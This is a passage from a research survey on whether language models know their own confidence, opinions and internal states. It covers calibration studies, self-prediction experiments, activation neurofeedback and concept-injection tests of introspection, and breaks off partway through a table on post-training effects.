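Liu and colleagues conclude that models' confidence is generally weak to moderate at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most studies also find overconfidence. In one study they cite, Cash and colleagues found that models, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence after a test to reflect how they had done. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence on difficult exam questions was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. At least one of those models was very weak (Gemma-3-4B got only 16% right), but newer and larger models have trouble too. On the age-guessing task, Claude Fable 5's confidence was barely related to whether it was right (a correlation of 0.12), and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong. That is a single unusual task, and a model could do badly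 on it and still judge its factual answers well.

Stated confidence is not always worse than token probability. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), the two separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well (AUROC 0.74 and 0.76), and stated confidence was better calibrated (ECE 0.13 against 0.20). Stated confidence also helped predict whether the model would keep its answer after checking it, even after accounting for token probability and whether the answer was right, so it contained information that token probability lacked. The comparison also depends on the language of the test. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found the two measures about equally well calibrated in English, but stated confidence was worse calibrated in African languages (ECE 0.56 against 0.43).

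Better reasoning does not necessarily improve metacognition. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Sha and colleagues in which long chains of thought made models more accurate but worse at judging their own answers, though the tasks only involved manipulating digits. They also cite a study by Barkan and colleagues in which reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting whether they would succeed.

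Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, suggest a partial explanation, that training can change when confidence is informative. They trained copies of one small model on the same mathematics problems by different methods and measured each copy's confidence by how strongly it favoured particular tokens. Before any reasoning, the original model's confidence predicted which problems it would solve with an AUROC of 0.59. After reinforcement learning this fell to 0.32, so the model was usually more confident about problems it went on to fail than about those it solved. Yet its confidence over a complete solution was useful. Taking a vote among only the most confident tenth of its solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered the accuracy of a copy trained by imitation from 59.8% to 54.4%. The measurement before reasoning uses only the first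 token of the reply, which may be a stock opening, so the 0.32 could reflect how the model starts its replies more than what it expects.

### Choosing whether to answer

Animals can't state their confidence as a percentage, so psychologists let them skip difficult trials and observe which trials they skip. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) adapted this test for four models. The researchers first asked 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the models' confidence. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. Low confidence the first time predicted abstaining the second time, and its effect was about ten times larger than that of other predictors, such as the question's subject. The researchers also controlled for each question's difficulty, which they measured by how often GPT-4o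 answered it correctly over 20 runs.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B with the activation pattern that distinguished 25 confident trials from 25 unconfident ones, all answered correctly. The model abstained less when steered towards high confidence and more when steered away from it. However, they had chosen the trials by subtracting the model's probability of abstaining from its confidence in its best answer, so the pattern may contain some inclination to abstain as well as confidence. Their analysis attributed most of the effect to probability shifting between abstaining and the real answers, which doesn't fully separate confidence from the inclination to abstain.

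In Ackerman's game, a model could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen, and the aim was for the pair to get as many right answers as possible. After Ackerman controlled for signs of difficulty such as topic and length, the correlation between being able to answer a question and choosing to answer it was never above 0.3. It reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman replaced actual correctness with the uncertainty in the model's token probabilities. Models therefore made some use of an internal signal, but it was often a poor guide to whether they were right. Newer models generally did better.

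Models can also adjust to how serious a mistake would be. When Servajean and Servajean described one of two answers as risky to get wrong, GPT-5 gave that answer less readily in every task, and the other two models did so in most.

### How training distorts confidence, and how to repair it

The formula for preference tuning shows how tuning can inflate token probabilities. Suppose a base model gives its most likely answer a probability of 80%, and tuning favours that answer with a reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.5. The odds rise from 4 to 1 to nearly 30 to 1, or 97%, although the model has no more information than before. Kadavath and colleagues could largely undo such changes in their own tuned models by raising the temperature to 2.5. With two options, this divides the logarithm of the odds by 2.5, which brings the 97% back to about 80%. They warned that a single adjustment might not be enough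 after more intensive training. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) instead adjusts the model and the correction together, so that reducing overconfidence doesn't make the model worse at the task.

Changing the temperature does little to help a model that has learned to write "95%" after every answer. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small tuned models report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, attribute this to rewards that depend only on whether the answer is right. Such rewards give nothing for either a confident mistake or an admission of uncertainty, so they don't discourage confident guessing.

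One remedy is to reward accurate confidence as well as right answers. If the model states a confidence q, training can give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract the Brier score, which is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.40 if the model states 100%, 0.33 if it states 90%, and 0.24, the minimum, if it states 60%. The model also has no reason to give bad answers on purpose just because it can be sure they are wrong. With honest confidence, an answer with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p − p(1 − p), or p², so better answers still get a higher reward.

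*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes two other methods that follow from different diagnoses. ADVICE is based on the assumption that models are overconfident partly because they ignore the answer they have just given, and ORCE trains the answer and the confidence separately. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that replacing a model's wrong answer with the correct one lowered the model's confidence about as much as other replacements did. The model seemed confident in whatever answer it had committed to, right or wrong, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that it ignores its answer.

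It is also not easy to teach a model to state how consistent its answers are. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried this with Gemma 3 4B. The planned experiment failed, and the method worked only after the researchers made changes.

### Self-monitoring or a sense of what is hard

A quiz contestant who is less confident about every question on quantum physics will probably have a good AUROC even if she knows nothing about her own memory, because most people get those questions wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) raises the same objection to tests of models, which could learn from their training text which questions people find difficult.

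Comparing two models can separate these explanations. Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same size on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions that only B got right and 41% on those that only A got right. General difficulty can't explain why each model was more confident on the questions it got right, but the differences were small, and the researchers had trained both models to make these predictions.

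Moran and Whiting looked for the same effect in 20 models without special training. They asked each model whether it could solve a problem, then took pairs of models that disagreed and checked whether the one that said yes did better. It rarely did so by more than chance would explain. On three of the tests, the average correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was between 0.03 and 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Among equally accurate models, the relationship disappeared everywhere except in mathematics. Reasoning models had often solved the mathematics problems before saying whether they could, which they could do without any prior sense of their own abilities.

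In six of seven comparisons, the average judgement of all 20 models also predicted a model's success better than that model's own judgement did. On general knowledge questions, for example, Claude 3 Haiku predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.62, while the group's average predicted it with an AUROC of 0.75.

This is strong evidence that models' expressed confidence mostly reflects a shared sense of difficulty. It is weaker evidence that models have no knowledge of their own abilities, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish 55% confidence from 95%. Ackerman's correlations remained after controlling for apparent difficulty, and the abstention results of Kumaran and colleagues remained after controlling for GPT-4o's accuracy. But a model may respond to signs of difficulty that neither control covers, so any remaining self-knowledge is probably small. Testing whether it gives the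 model privileged access to its own abilities would also require a comparison with what outsiders can predict.

### Confidence in an opinion

A verdict on cannabis has no answer key, so an investigator has to check other things that "80%" might mean.

The confidence figure a model gives might describe its own uncertainty. Researchers call the match between expressed and internal uncertainty faithful calibration, and they can test it without knowing the correct answer. If a model says it is 80% sure but gives the opposite answer in half of its repeated runs, its stated confidence doesn't match its behaviour. Liu and colleagues report that leading models mostly fail such tests on factual questions. Telling a model that it has good metacognition improved the match, and so did rewarding accurate self-assessment in training.

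The figure might instead be a forecast of the model's later verdict. The investigator could ask how likely the model is to still favour legalisation after reading the best case for prohibition, then show it that case in fresh conversations. After repeating this on several hundred disputed questions, the investigator could compare the forecasts with the outcomes and calculate an ECE and an AUROC as usual. The test measures how well a model knows its own opinions rather than how well founded they are, so a model that gave way to every argument would still be perfectly calibrated if it had predicted that it would.

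The 80% might also be the chance that legalisation would do more good than harm. The investigator can eventually score the forecasts behind that judgement, such as forecasts of revenue, addiction and road deaths, but cannot score the weight the model gives to a person's freedom to take risks.

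## Testing whether self-reports use anything an outsider lacks

A colleague can often predict how someone will vote at a meeting, so a person who correctly predicts her own vote hasn't necessarily looked inward. The same is true of a model that correctly reports its opinion or confidence, so an investigator has to compare the report with what an outsider could work out from the same evidence. In Moran and Whiting's comparison, a model's own judgement usually did worse than the average judgement of the group.

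### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, which means the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce. Suppose a model writes three paragraphs in favour of legal cannabis and then says it supports legalisation. Anyone who read the paragraphs could infer this, so the report isn't evidence of privileged access, even if it is true.

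The second condition is that the report comes from a second-order representation, which is an internal state about another of the model's internal states. Using activations is not enough, because every computation in a language model uses them, including classifying a film review as positive or negative, and nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues compare second-order representation to reflection in some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

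Accurate reports can't establish the second condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule might nearly always be right, but it would work like the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends in the heat without representing the temperature as anything. A state would be better evidence if it responded to many kinds of abnormal processing, if the model also used it for other purposes, such as hedging an answer, and if researchers could separate it from its usual trigger. Singh and colleagues offer no direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

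### A model that names its own temperature

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter version of the first condition, under which a model introspects only if its way of learning about an internal state is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with full access to a model could eventually work out almost anything about it. A model's report would be useful if it took little computation and revealed something a researcher would need a computationally demanding probe to find.

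Song and colleagues were responding to a much weaker definition from *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025), which counts a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. This definition still excludes many self-reports. For example, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants, and its description of the creative process included reading the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. Comșa and Shanahan dismiss the description as an imitation of how human writers talk.

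They do accept some of Gemini's reports of its temperature setting. They asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether the setting was high or low. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The report meets their definition because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer.

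Song and colleagues reply with the case of an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man can then correctly say whether he has a fever, and his body temperature helped cause his answer, but he hasn't introspected. Similarly, anyone can guess the setting by reading Gemini's sentence.

To test this, they asked two GPT and two Gemini models for factual sentences, "crazy" sentences, or sentences of no particular kind, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, each model also judged the temperature used for sentences by the other three. Models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and neither kind of judgment was more accurate than guessing.

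These results show that the reports followed the style of the text. The results reveal little about whether a model can access its internal states. The software applies the temperature after the model computes its scores for the next token, so even a model that could inspect all its activations wouldn't find the setting there.

### Self-knowledge without an inner view

Some philosophers, such as Peter Carruthers, hold inferential theories of self-knowledge, on which a person works out what she thinks in much the same way as she works out what other people think. A woman who notices that she has missed every meeting of the parish council may conclude that she doesn't care about it. A model that read its own transcripts and inferred that it favours legal cannabis would know its opinion in this sense, though no better than anyone else who read them.

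Alex Byrne instead argues that people learn what they believe by considering the question itself. If you ask a woman whether she thinks it will rain, she looks at the sky. A model could answer "Do you think cannabis should be legal?" by considering whether cannabis should be legal and reporting its conclusion. It wouldn't need a state that is about its belief, but it would still have an advantage over outsiders, because an outsider who considered the same question would reach his own conclusion rather than the model's.

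Singh and colleagues criticize only the claim that models can inspect their own hidden states, and they accept that inferential self-knowledge is easier to achieve. A model could fail their conditions and still know its opinions by inference.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict their own behaviour. For example, they showed a model the start of a number sequence and asked whether the number it would give next was even or odd. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the sequence alone in a separate conversation to see how it continued. They asked about a property of the number because a model asked for the number itself could ignore the rest of the question and just continue the sequence.

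Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its average accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test whether an outsider could learn as much, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model.

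In another experiment, the researchers gave a model further training that changed its behaviour but included no predictions. The model's predictions still changed to match the new behaviour. If it had only memorised a description of its old behaviour, it would have kept predicting its old answers.

The ability was narrow, as models struggled to predict features of longer outputs, such as stories, and their training didn't help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally work out what it would answer and then report the relevant property of that answer. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but it wouldn't require any state that is about another state. The process resembles Byrne's procedure, in which considering the question is enough.

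Whether the result meets Song and colleagues' condition depends on whether the outsider may run Llama. They cite the result as evidence of privileged access, and Llama did predict its own answers better than an outsider that had only studied its past behaviour. But an outsider who could run Llama would give it the number sequence and look at the answer, which takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction and is far more reliable.

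Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models that had no special training in self-prediction. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of one's own reply
- predict, without reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma one would choose after reasoning
- work out which of five similar questions led to a given reply
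- write clues from which a fresh copy of oneself can guess a secret word

Scores on the first task ranged from 38% to 60%, while nearly every model scored above 90% on the last. Overall, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). This comparison is a weaker control than Binder and colleagues' because the other models hadn't trained on the behaviour they were predicting. Some of the gap may close if they train on enough examples.

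The most striking result came from the dilemmas, where GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the prompt, which they suggest leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, GPT-5.2 may do better because it thinks harder about the dilemma, not because it knows anything about itself. A useful control would be to ask for a careful but immediate answer, without mentioning later choices.

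### Reporting trained preferences

Singh and colleagues think the most carefully controlled positive result comes from an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose products on behalf of 100 imaginary people, such as one buying a condo and another buying a refrigerator. Each product had five numerical attributes, and the researchers gave each person a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. The training data included 5,000 choices determined by these weights, but not the weights themselves.

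The models learned the preferences well, since the weights behind their new choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for one model and 0.87 for the other. When the researchers asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each attribute, their answers correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. A correlation of 0.54 means the answers accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights. For models without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what buyers want can't explain the result. The trained models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they made those choices in other conversations.

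Plunkett's team then trained the models on examples of accurate reports. This raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for products the examples hadn't covered. For preferences that nobody had deliberately given the models, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This second result is more relevant to opinions, because an investigator who asks about cannabis also wants to know about a preference the model already has.

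An outsider who observed enough choices could estimate the weights, as the researchers did. The models had an advantage only over someone who saw just the question. It is also unclear whether the second condition was met, because training on the choices may have given a model a stored fact about its preferences, which it later recalled without observing itself decide anything.

Models can also describe simpler habits. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Betley and colleagues found that models trained to make risky choices could describe this tendency when asked, and Bozoukov and colleagues found that an activation pattern specific to the habit could account for the ability. Such a pattern might make a model both prefer gambles and be more likely to write "risk" when describing itself. The description would then be true because the same pattern caused it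 and the habit, even if no state in the model represented the habit.

### Predicting labels made from activations

A more direct approach is to ask a model about its activations. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live signal from their own brains and learn to change it. The researchers used short first-person descriptions of good and bad behaviour, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They took four steps:

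1. They ran each sentence through the model and averaged its activations at one layer.
2. They measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction and turned the result into a label, 0 or 1.
3. They showed the model a series of sentences with their labels, without explaining what the labels meant.
4. They gave the model a new sentence and asked for its label.

One of the directions came from a probe trained to tell moral from immoral behaviour. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked from most to least by how much the activations vary along them. Llama 3.1 8B predicted the labels better as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on the early components than on the later ones. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor some of their activations, but far from all.

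An outsider could do well on the moral direction without access to the model. After enough examples, he would notice that one label went with good behaviour and the other with bad, and he would label the next sentence by reading it.

Singh and colleagues checked whether the model might be doing the same. They shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, so that it found an arbitrary direction. The labels in the task still came from the model's own activations but no longer had anything to do with morality. The model's accuracy fell almost to the accuracy of always choosing the more common label. For the first principal component, they trained simple classifiers on the vectors that the sentence's tokens start with, before the model has processed them. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

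The shuffled directions may be an unfair test, since a model could monitor states that matter for its tasks without monitoring arbitrary ones. But the model succeeded only where a reader of the text could too, so its success is not evidence of privileged access. A better test would use a state that matters for the model's tasks but can't be inferred from its text.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for one in conflicts between what a model knows and what it reads. A prompt might say that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York, and then ask for the capital. To measure how strongly each answer figured in the model's reasoning, they copied activations from the reasoning into separate runs that began "Sure, I'll tell you about" and checked which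 city the model then mentioned. If 30 of 100 activations led to a mention of Paris, the "belief dominance" of Paris would be 0.3.

They sorted these scores into low, medium and high, showed the model 30 labelled questions, and asked it to label others. Llama and Gemma chose the right label 42–54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the same labels. One classifier received only the starting vectors for the subject of the question and the false answer, such as "France" and "New York". It did not receive the question, the source, or any sign that the prompt contained a false claim.

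| Model | Answer whose dominance the label describes | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | True | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | False | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | True | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | False | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers picked up something simple, such as how often a name appears in writing, since models tend to know more about common names. The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from 450 examples and the models from only 30. The comparison therefore shows that the names contain enough information to do the task this well, but not that the models relied on it.

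Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also found that, on questions where Llama and Gemma had different patterns of belief dominance, each model predicted its own labels better than the other model's. A cue that both models could read equally well from the text wouldn't obviously produce this difference. But the models also differ in how familiar they are with a name, and that familiarity could affect both how strong a model's belief is and what label it guesses. Using it might count as privileged access, though familiarity with a name isn't a representation of a belief.

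The researchers also added an activation pattern for the false answer while Gemma was choosing a label, leaving the text unchanged. The share of "high" labels for that answer rose from 17% to 47%, while adding a pattern for an unrelated answer made little difference. Singh and colleagues reply that if a model works out the label from the names, interfering with its representation of a name will change the label, whether or not the model monitors its beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues agree that only a closer study of the mechanism could confirm a second-order state.

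### Changing a score without changing the text

Ji-An and colleagues also found that models could move their activations towards a chosen label. But a model asked to produce the "moral" label could do so just by writing a kind sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, September 2026) prevented this by telling four models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score computed from its activations. The models were told to maximise the score but were given no explanation of it. An outsider reading the conversation couldn't tell what the score measured.

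In some sessions the model scored higher when its activations read one way, such as positive sentiment, and in others when they read the opposite way. A model in control of its activations would have moved them in opposite directions in the two kinds of session. The activations differed significantly in this way in 45 of 120 comparisons, but the differences were all small, and more than half came from the sentiment data.

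*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) distinguished control over activations from the choice of words. It used 42 activation scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. When Gemma-4-31B could write its own sentences, it moved its scores by an average of 24 points in 20 turns, on a scale where nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a range of 100. But it moved other models' scores by similar amounts when it wrote sentences for them. Apparently it had learned from the feedback which sentences scored well, and a model can do that without access to its own activations.

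With the sentence fixed, three of ten models still showed some control. After 30 turns, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.4 points higher when it was trying to raise the score than when it was trying to lower it. The same gap was 1.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B and reached 1.8 for Qwen3.5-27B. The choice of words can't explain these gaps, so they are better evidence of control than Ji-An and colleagues' results, though the effects are tiny. Baldelli and colleagues don't claim that the effects amount to introspection. Control can occur without introspection, as when a person makes her heart beat faster by thinking about an exam but can't tell how fast it is beating.

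### Forecasting an answer about cannabis

For an opinion, an investigator could test whether a model can forecast its answer to a reworded question better than an outsider who has read the same transcripts. One question would give too few results, so the test needs several hundred contested questions, including the one about cannabis:

1. Write several wordings of each question, put all but one of them to the model 20 times each, and save the transcripts.
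2. In a fresh conversation, show the model the transcripts for a question and the unused wording. Ask how likely it is to say yes, and don't let it reason in writing first.
3. Give the same material to other models that have trained on many examples of this model's answers, and to a simple classifier that sees only the text.
4. Put the unused wording to the model 20 times and compare every forecast with the share of yeses.

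Suppose the model answers yes to "Should the law permit cannabis?" in 14 of 20 runs, or 70%. If it forecast 75% and an outsider forecast 90%, their squared errors would be 0.0025 and 0.04. Given what Moran and Whiting found, the model would have to beat the outsiders' average forecast as well as each individual one. The test should focus on questions where rewording sometimes changes the answer. If the model always answers yes, anyone who has read the transcripts will forecast yes, and the model can't forecast more accurately.

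Two variations would help explain a success. In one, the investigator tells the model that the transcripts came from a different system. If it forecasts just as well, its advantage comes from having the same weights as the system that will answer, and it doesn't need to recognise the answers as its own. In the other, which follows Binder and colleagues, the investigator trains the model to oppose legalisation, using examples that contain no forecasts, and then shows it the old transcripts. These would mislead an outsider, but a model with privileged access should forecast its new answers.

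A model could pass all of this by silently answering the reworded question, which would satisfy Byrne but not Singh and colleagues. Its forecast would also save the investigator very little work, because putting the new question to the model is as easy as asking for a forecast. Forecasts would be more useful where the real test takes a lot of time or effort, such as finding out whether the model would still favour legalisation after weeks of work for a client who opposes it. That is much harder to predict than the single words, numbers or choices that Binder and colleagues' models predicted correctly.

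## Testing whether a model notices changes to its internal states

A model can predict its own answer by silently answering the question, so researchers need a test without that shortcut. One option, used in concept injection, is to change something inside the model without changing the conversation, then ask whether the model notices. The researchers know whether they made the change, but an outsider who reads only the text doesn't.

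### How concept injection works

Lindsey used the method on Anthropic's Claude models. For the concept of bread, the steps are:

1. Send the model the request "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it replies. Do the same with many other words, and subtract their average from the result for bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
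3. Add the bread pattern to the activations at the same layer, starting just before the question and continuing throughout the reply.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
5. Repeat the conversation without the injection.

If h is the list of activations at the chosen layer and v is the pattern for bread, the injection replaces h with

h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength. The detection rate is the share of injected trials in which the model claims to notice something, and the false-alarm rate is the share of uninjected trials in which it does. Identification means naming the right concept.

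Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the reply is coherent and the model claims to detect a thought before naming the injected concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer the injection by reading its own reply.

Naming the concept proves little by itself, because a model can do it without knowing anything about its own state. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while pushing it to write "love". The model will probably begin with "I am thinking about", because that is how people answer such questions, and then write "love" because of the push. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report that Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett regard a model's claim that it detected an injection as the better test, because the pattern for a concept such as bread has no direct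 connection with the idea of an injection.

### How often Claude noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the publicly released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Their actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below the 20% success rate.

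Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It usually denied noticing anything when the injection was too weak. If the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the reply. For example, a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that vegetables were good for it instead of answering. Sometimes the concept affected the reply even though the model didn't report it. When injected with "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Successful replies often included vivid descriptions of how the thought felt. Lindsey could not check these descriptions and warns that they may be invented.

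A model injected with the concept of bread might claim to detect a thought only because this gives it a chance to write about bread. Lindsey therefore gave the model another chance to do so by telling it to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. Random patterns had to be far stronger than the concept patterns before it reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

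These results depend on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one, but only 2 of the 50 replies to injections suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* found that Llama-3.3-70B, while being pushed off topic, sometimes wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the user's question, without being asked whether it noticed anything. But by then the model had begun to answer badly, so it could have noticed the problem by reading its own text.

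### Injected thoughts, text and unintended words

Lindsey tested whether injecting a concept such as "bread" makes a model hallucinate that word in its input. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. Every model could do both far more often than chance, so the injection hadn't simply replaced the text. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the main experiment, because a push towards "bread" is enough to make a model say "bread" when asked for a word.

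In another test, Lindsey replaced the model's reply to a sentence with one unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" before the forced reply, Opus 4 and 4.1 were more likely to call the word intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the reply didn't have a similar effect. The models therefore seem to check a forced word partly against an earlier internal plan, not only the text. They can also be wrong about what they intended if someone alters that plan.

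This effect was strongest just over halfway through the layers, whereas reports of injected thoughts peaked in later layers. Lindsey takes the difference as evidence that the model uses several narrow mechanisms rather than a general ability to inspect its internal states.

Lindsey also told models to think about a word, such as "aquariums", while writing an unrelated sentence. The word's activation pattern was stronger than when models were told not to think about it, though it was often above its usual level in both cases. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as telling models to do so. Models had very little control over their activations in Baldelli and colleagues' experiment, where they had to discover from a score which ones to change. Lindsey's models had a much easier task because they were told the target, and Lindsey acknowledges that a model may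 not need introspection to do it.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

Later work suggests that noticing an injection and naming the injected concept are largely separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 4% to 54% of its usable replies but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the ranges were 4% to 32% and 1% to 13%. Neither model gave a false alarm in trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

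The wrong guesses show that the models had little information about the concepts they had detected. The guesses weren't related to the injected concepts, whereas a model that had partly recognised "ocean" might be expected to guess "lake" or "wave". Most wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%.

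Lederman and Mahowald then found ways to change identification much more than detection:

- They made the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation, where it would normally have said "Ok". In Qwen, this raised identification by up to 18 percentage points and detection by up to 11.
- They stopped the injection just before the reply. Qwen detected injections almost as often as before, but when the injection was in the middle or later layers, it mentioned the concept much less often.
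- They measured when each guess appeared. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words on average at one layer.

They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual, and that the continuing injection then pushes the right word into the reply. They compare this to the 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour. If they are right, correctly naming the concept adds little to the evidence of self-knowledge in Lindsey's 20%.

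*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that a search of the same Llama model found no reply that met Lindsey's full standard. When the injection was strong enough for the model to name the concept reliably, its replies were nonsense. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lederman and Mahowald, who left incoherent replies out of their rates and say that their automated grader was sometimes too lenient about correct guesses. The comparison shows how much the result of a replication can depend on what counts as a success.

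### Signals that fade before the reply

In the experiment where a model denied an injection that its activations had registered, Kulveit's team applied the injection only during an earlier exchange and removed it before asking their question. The software stores some of the numbers it computes for earlier tokens, so traces of the injection remained available when the model answered. Any detection had to rely on these traces.

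When the researchers asked the model about an injected thought, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. After they added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and summarized Lindsey's findings, the probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. Documents of similar length about gardening or the history of human introspection helped much less.

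The team examined the model's activations with the logit lens, which converts activations from earlier layers into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. The signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48 of 64, was strongest around layers 58 to 62, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern. Even when their models went on to deny an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

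The activations also contained information about which concept the researchers had injected. The team gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer. With the best prompt, the model picked the injected concept 99.9% of the time when it was "programming", but never when it was "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that such a result shows only that traces of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and Kulveit's team accepts this.

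The document's effect did not hold in every case. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The main Qwen model was most accurate, at 84%, when it was asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and the document was meaningless filler text. But a model could answer that question from the strength of the concept alone, without detecting any interference. A model that denies noticing a change under one prompt may therefore still have detected it, so the denial is weak evidence, and success under one prompt may not carry over to another.

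### How post-training creates these reports and hides them

Macar and colleagues studied where the ability comes from, mostly in Gemma 3 27B. The table shows how often three versions of the model claimed to detect an injected thought.

| Version | With an injection | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Finished model | 10.8% | 0% |
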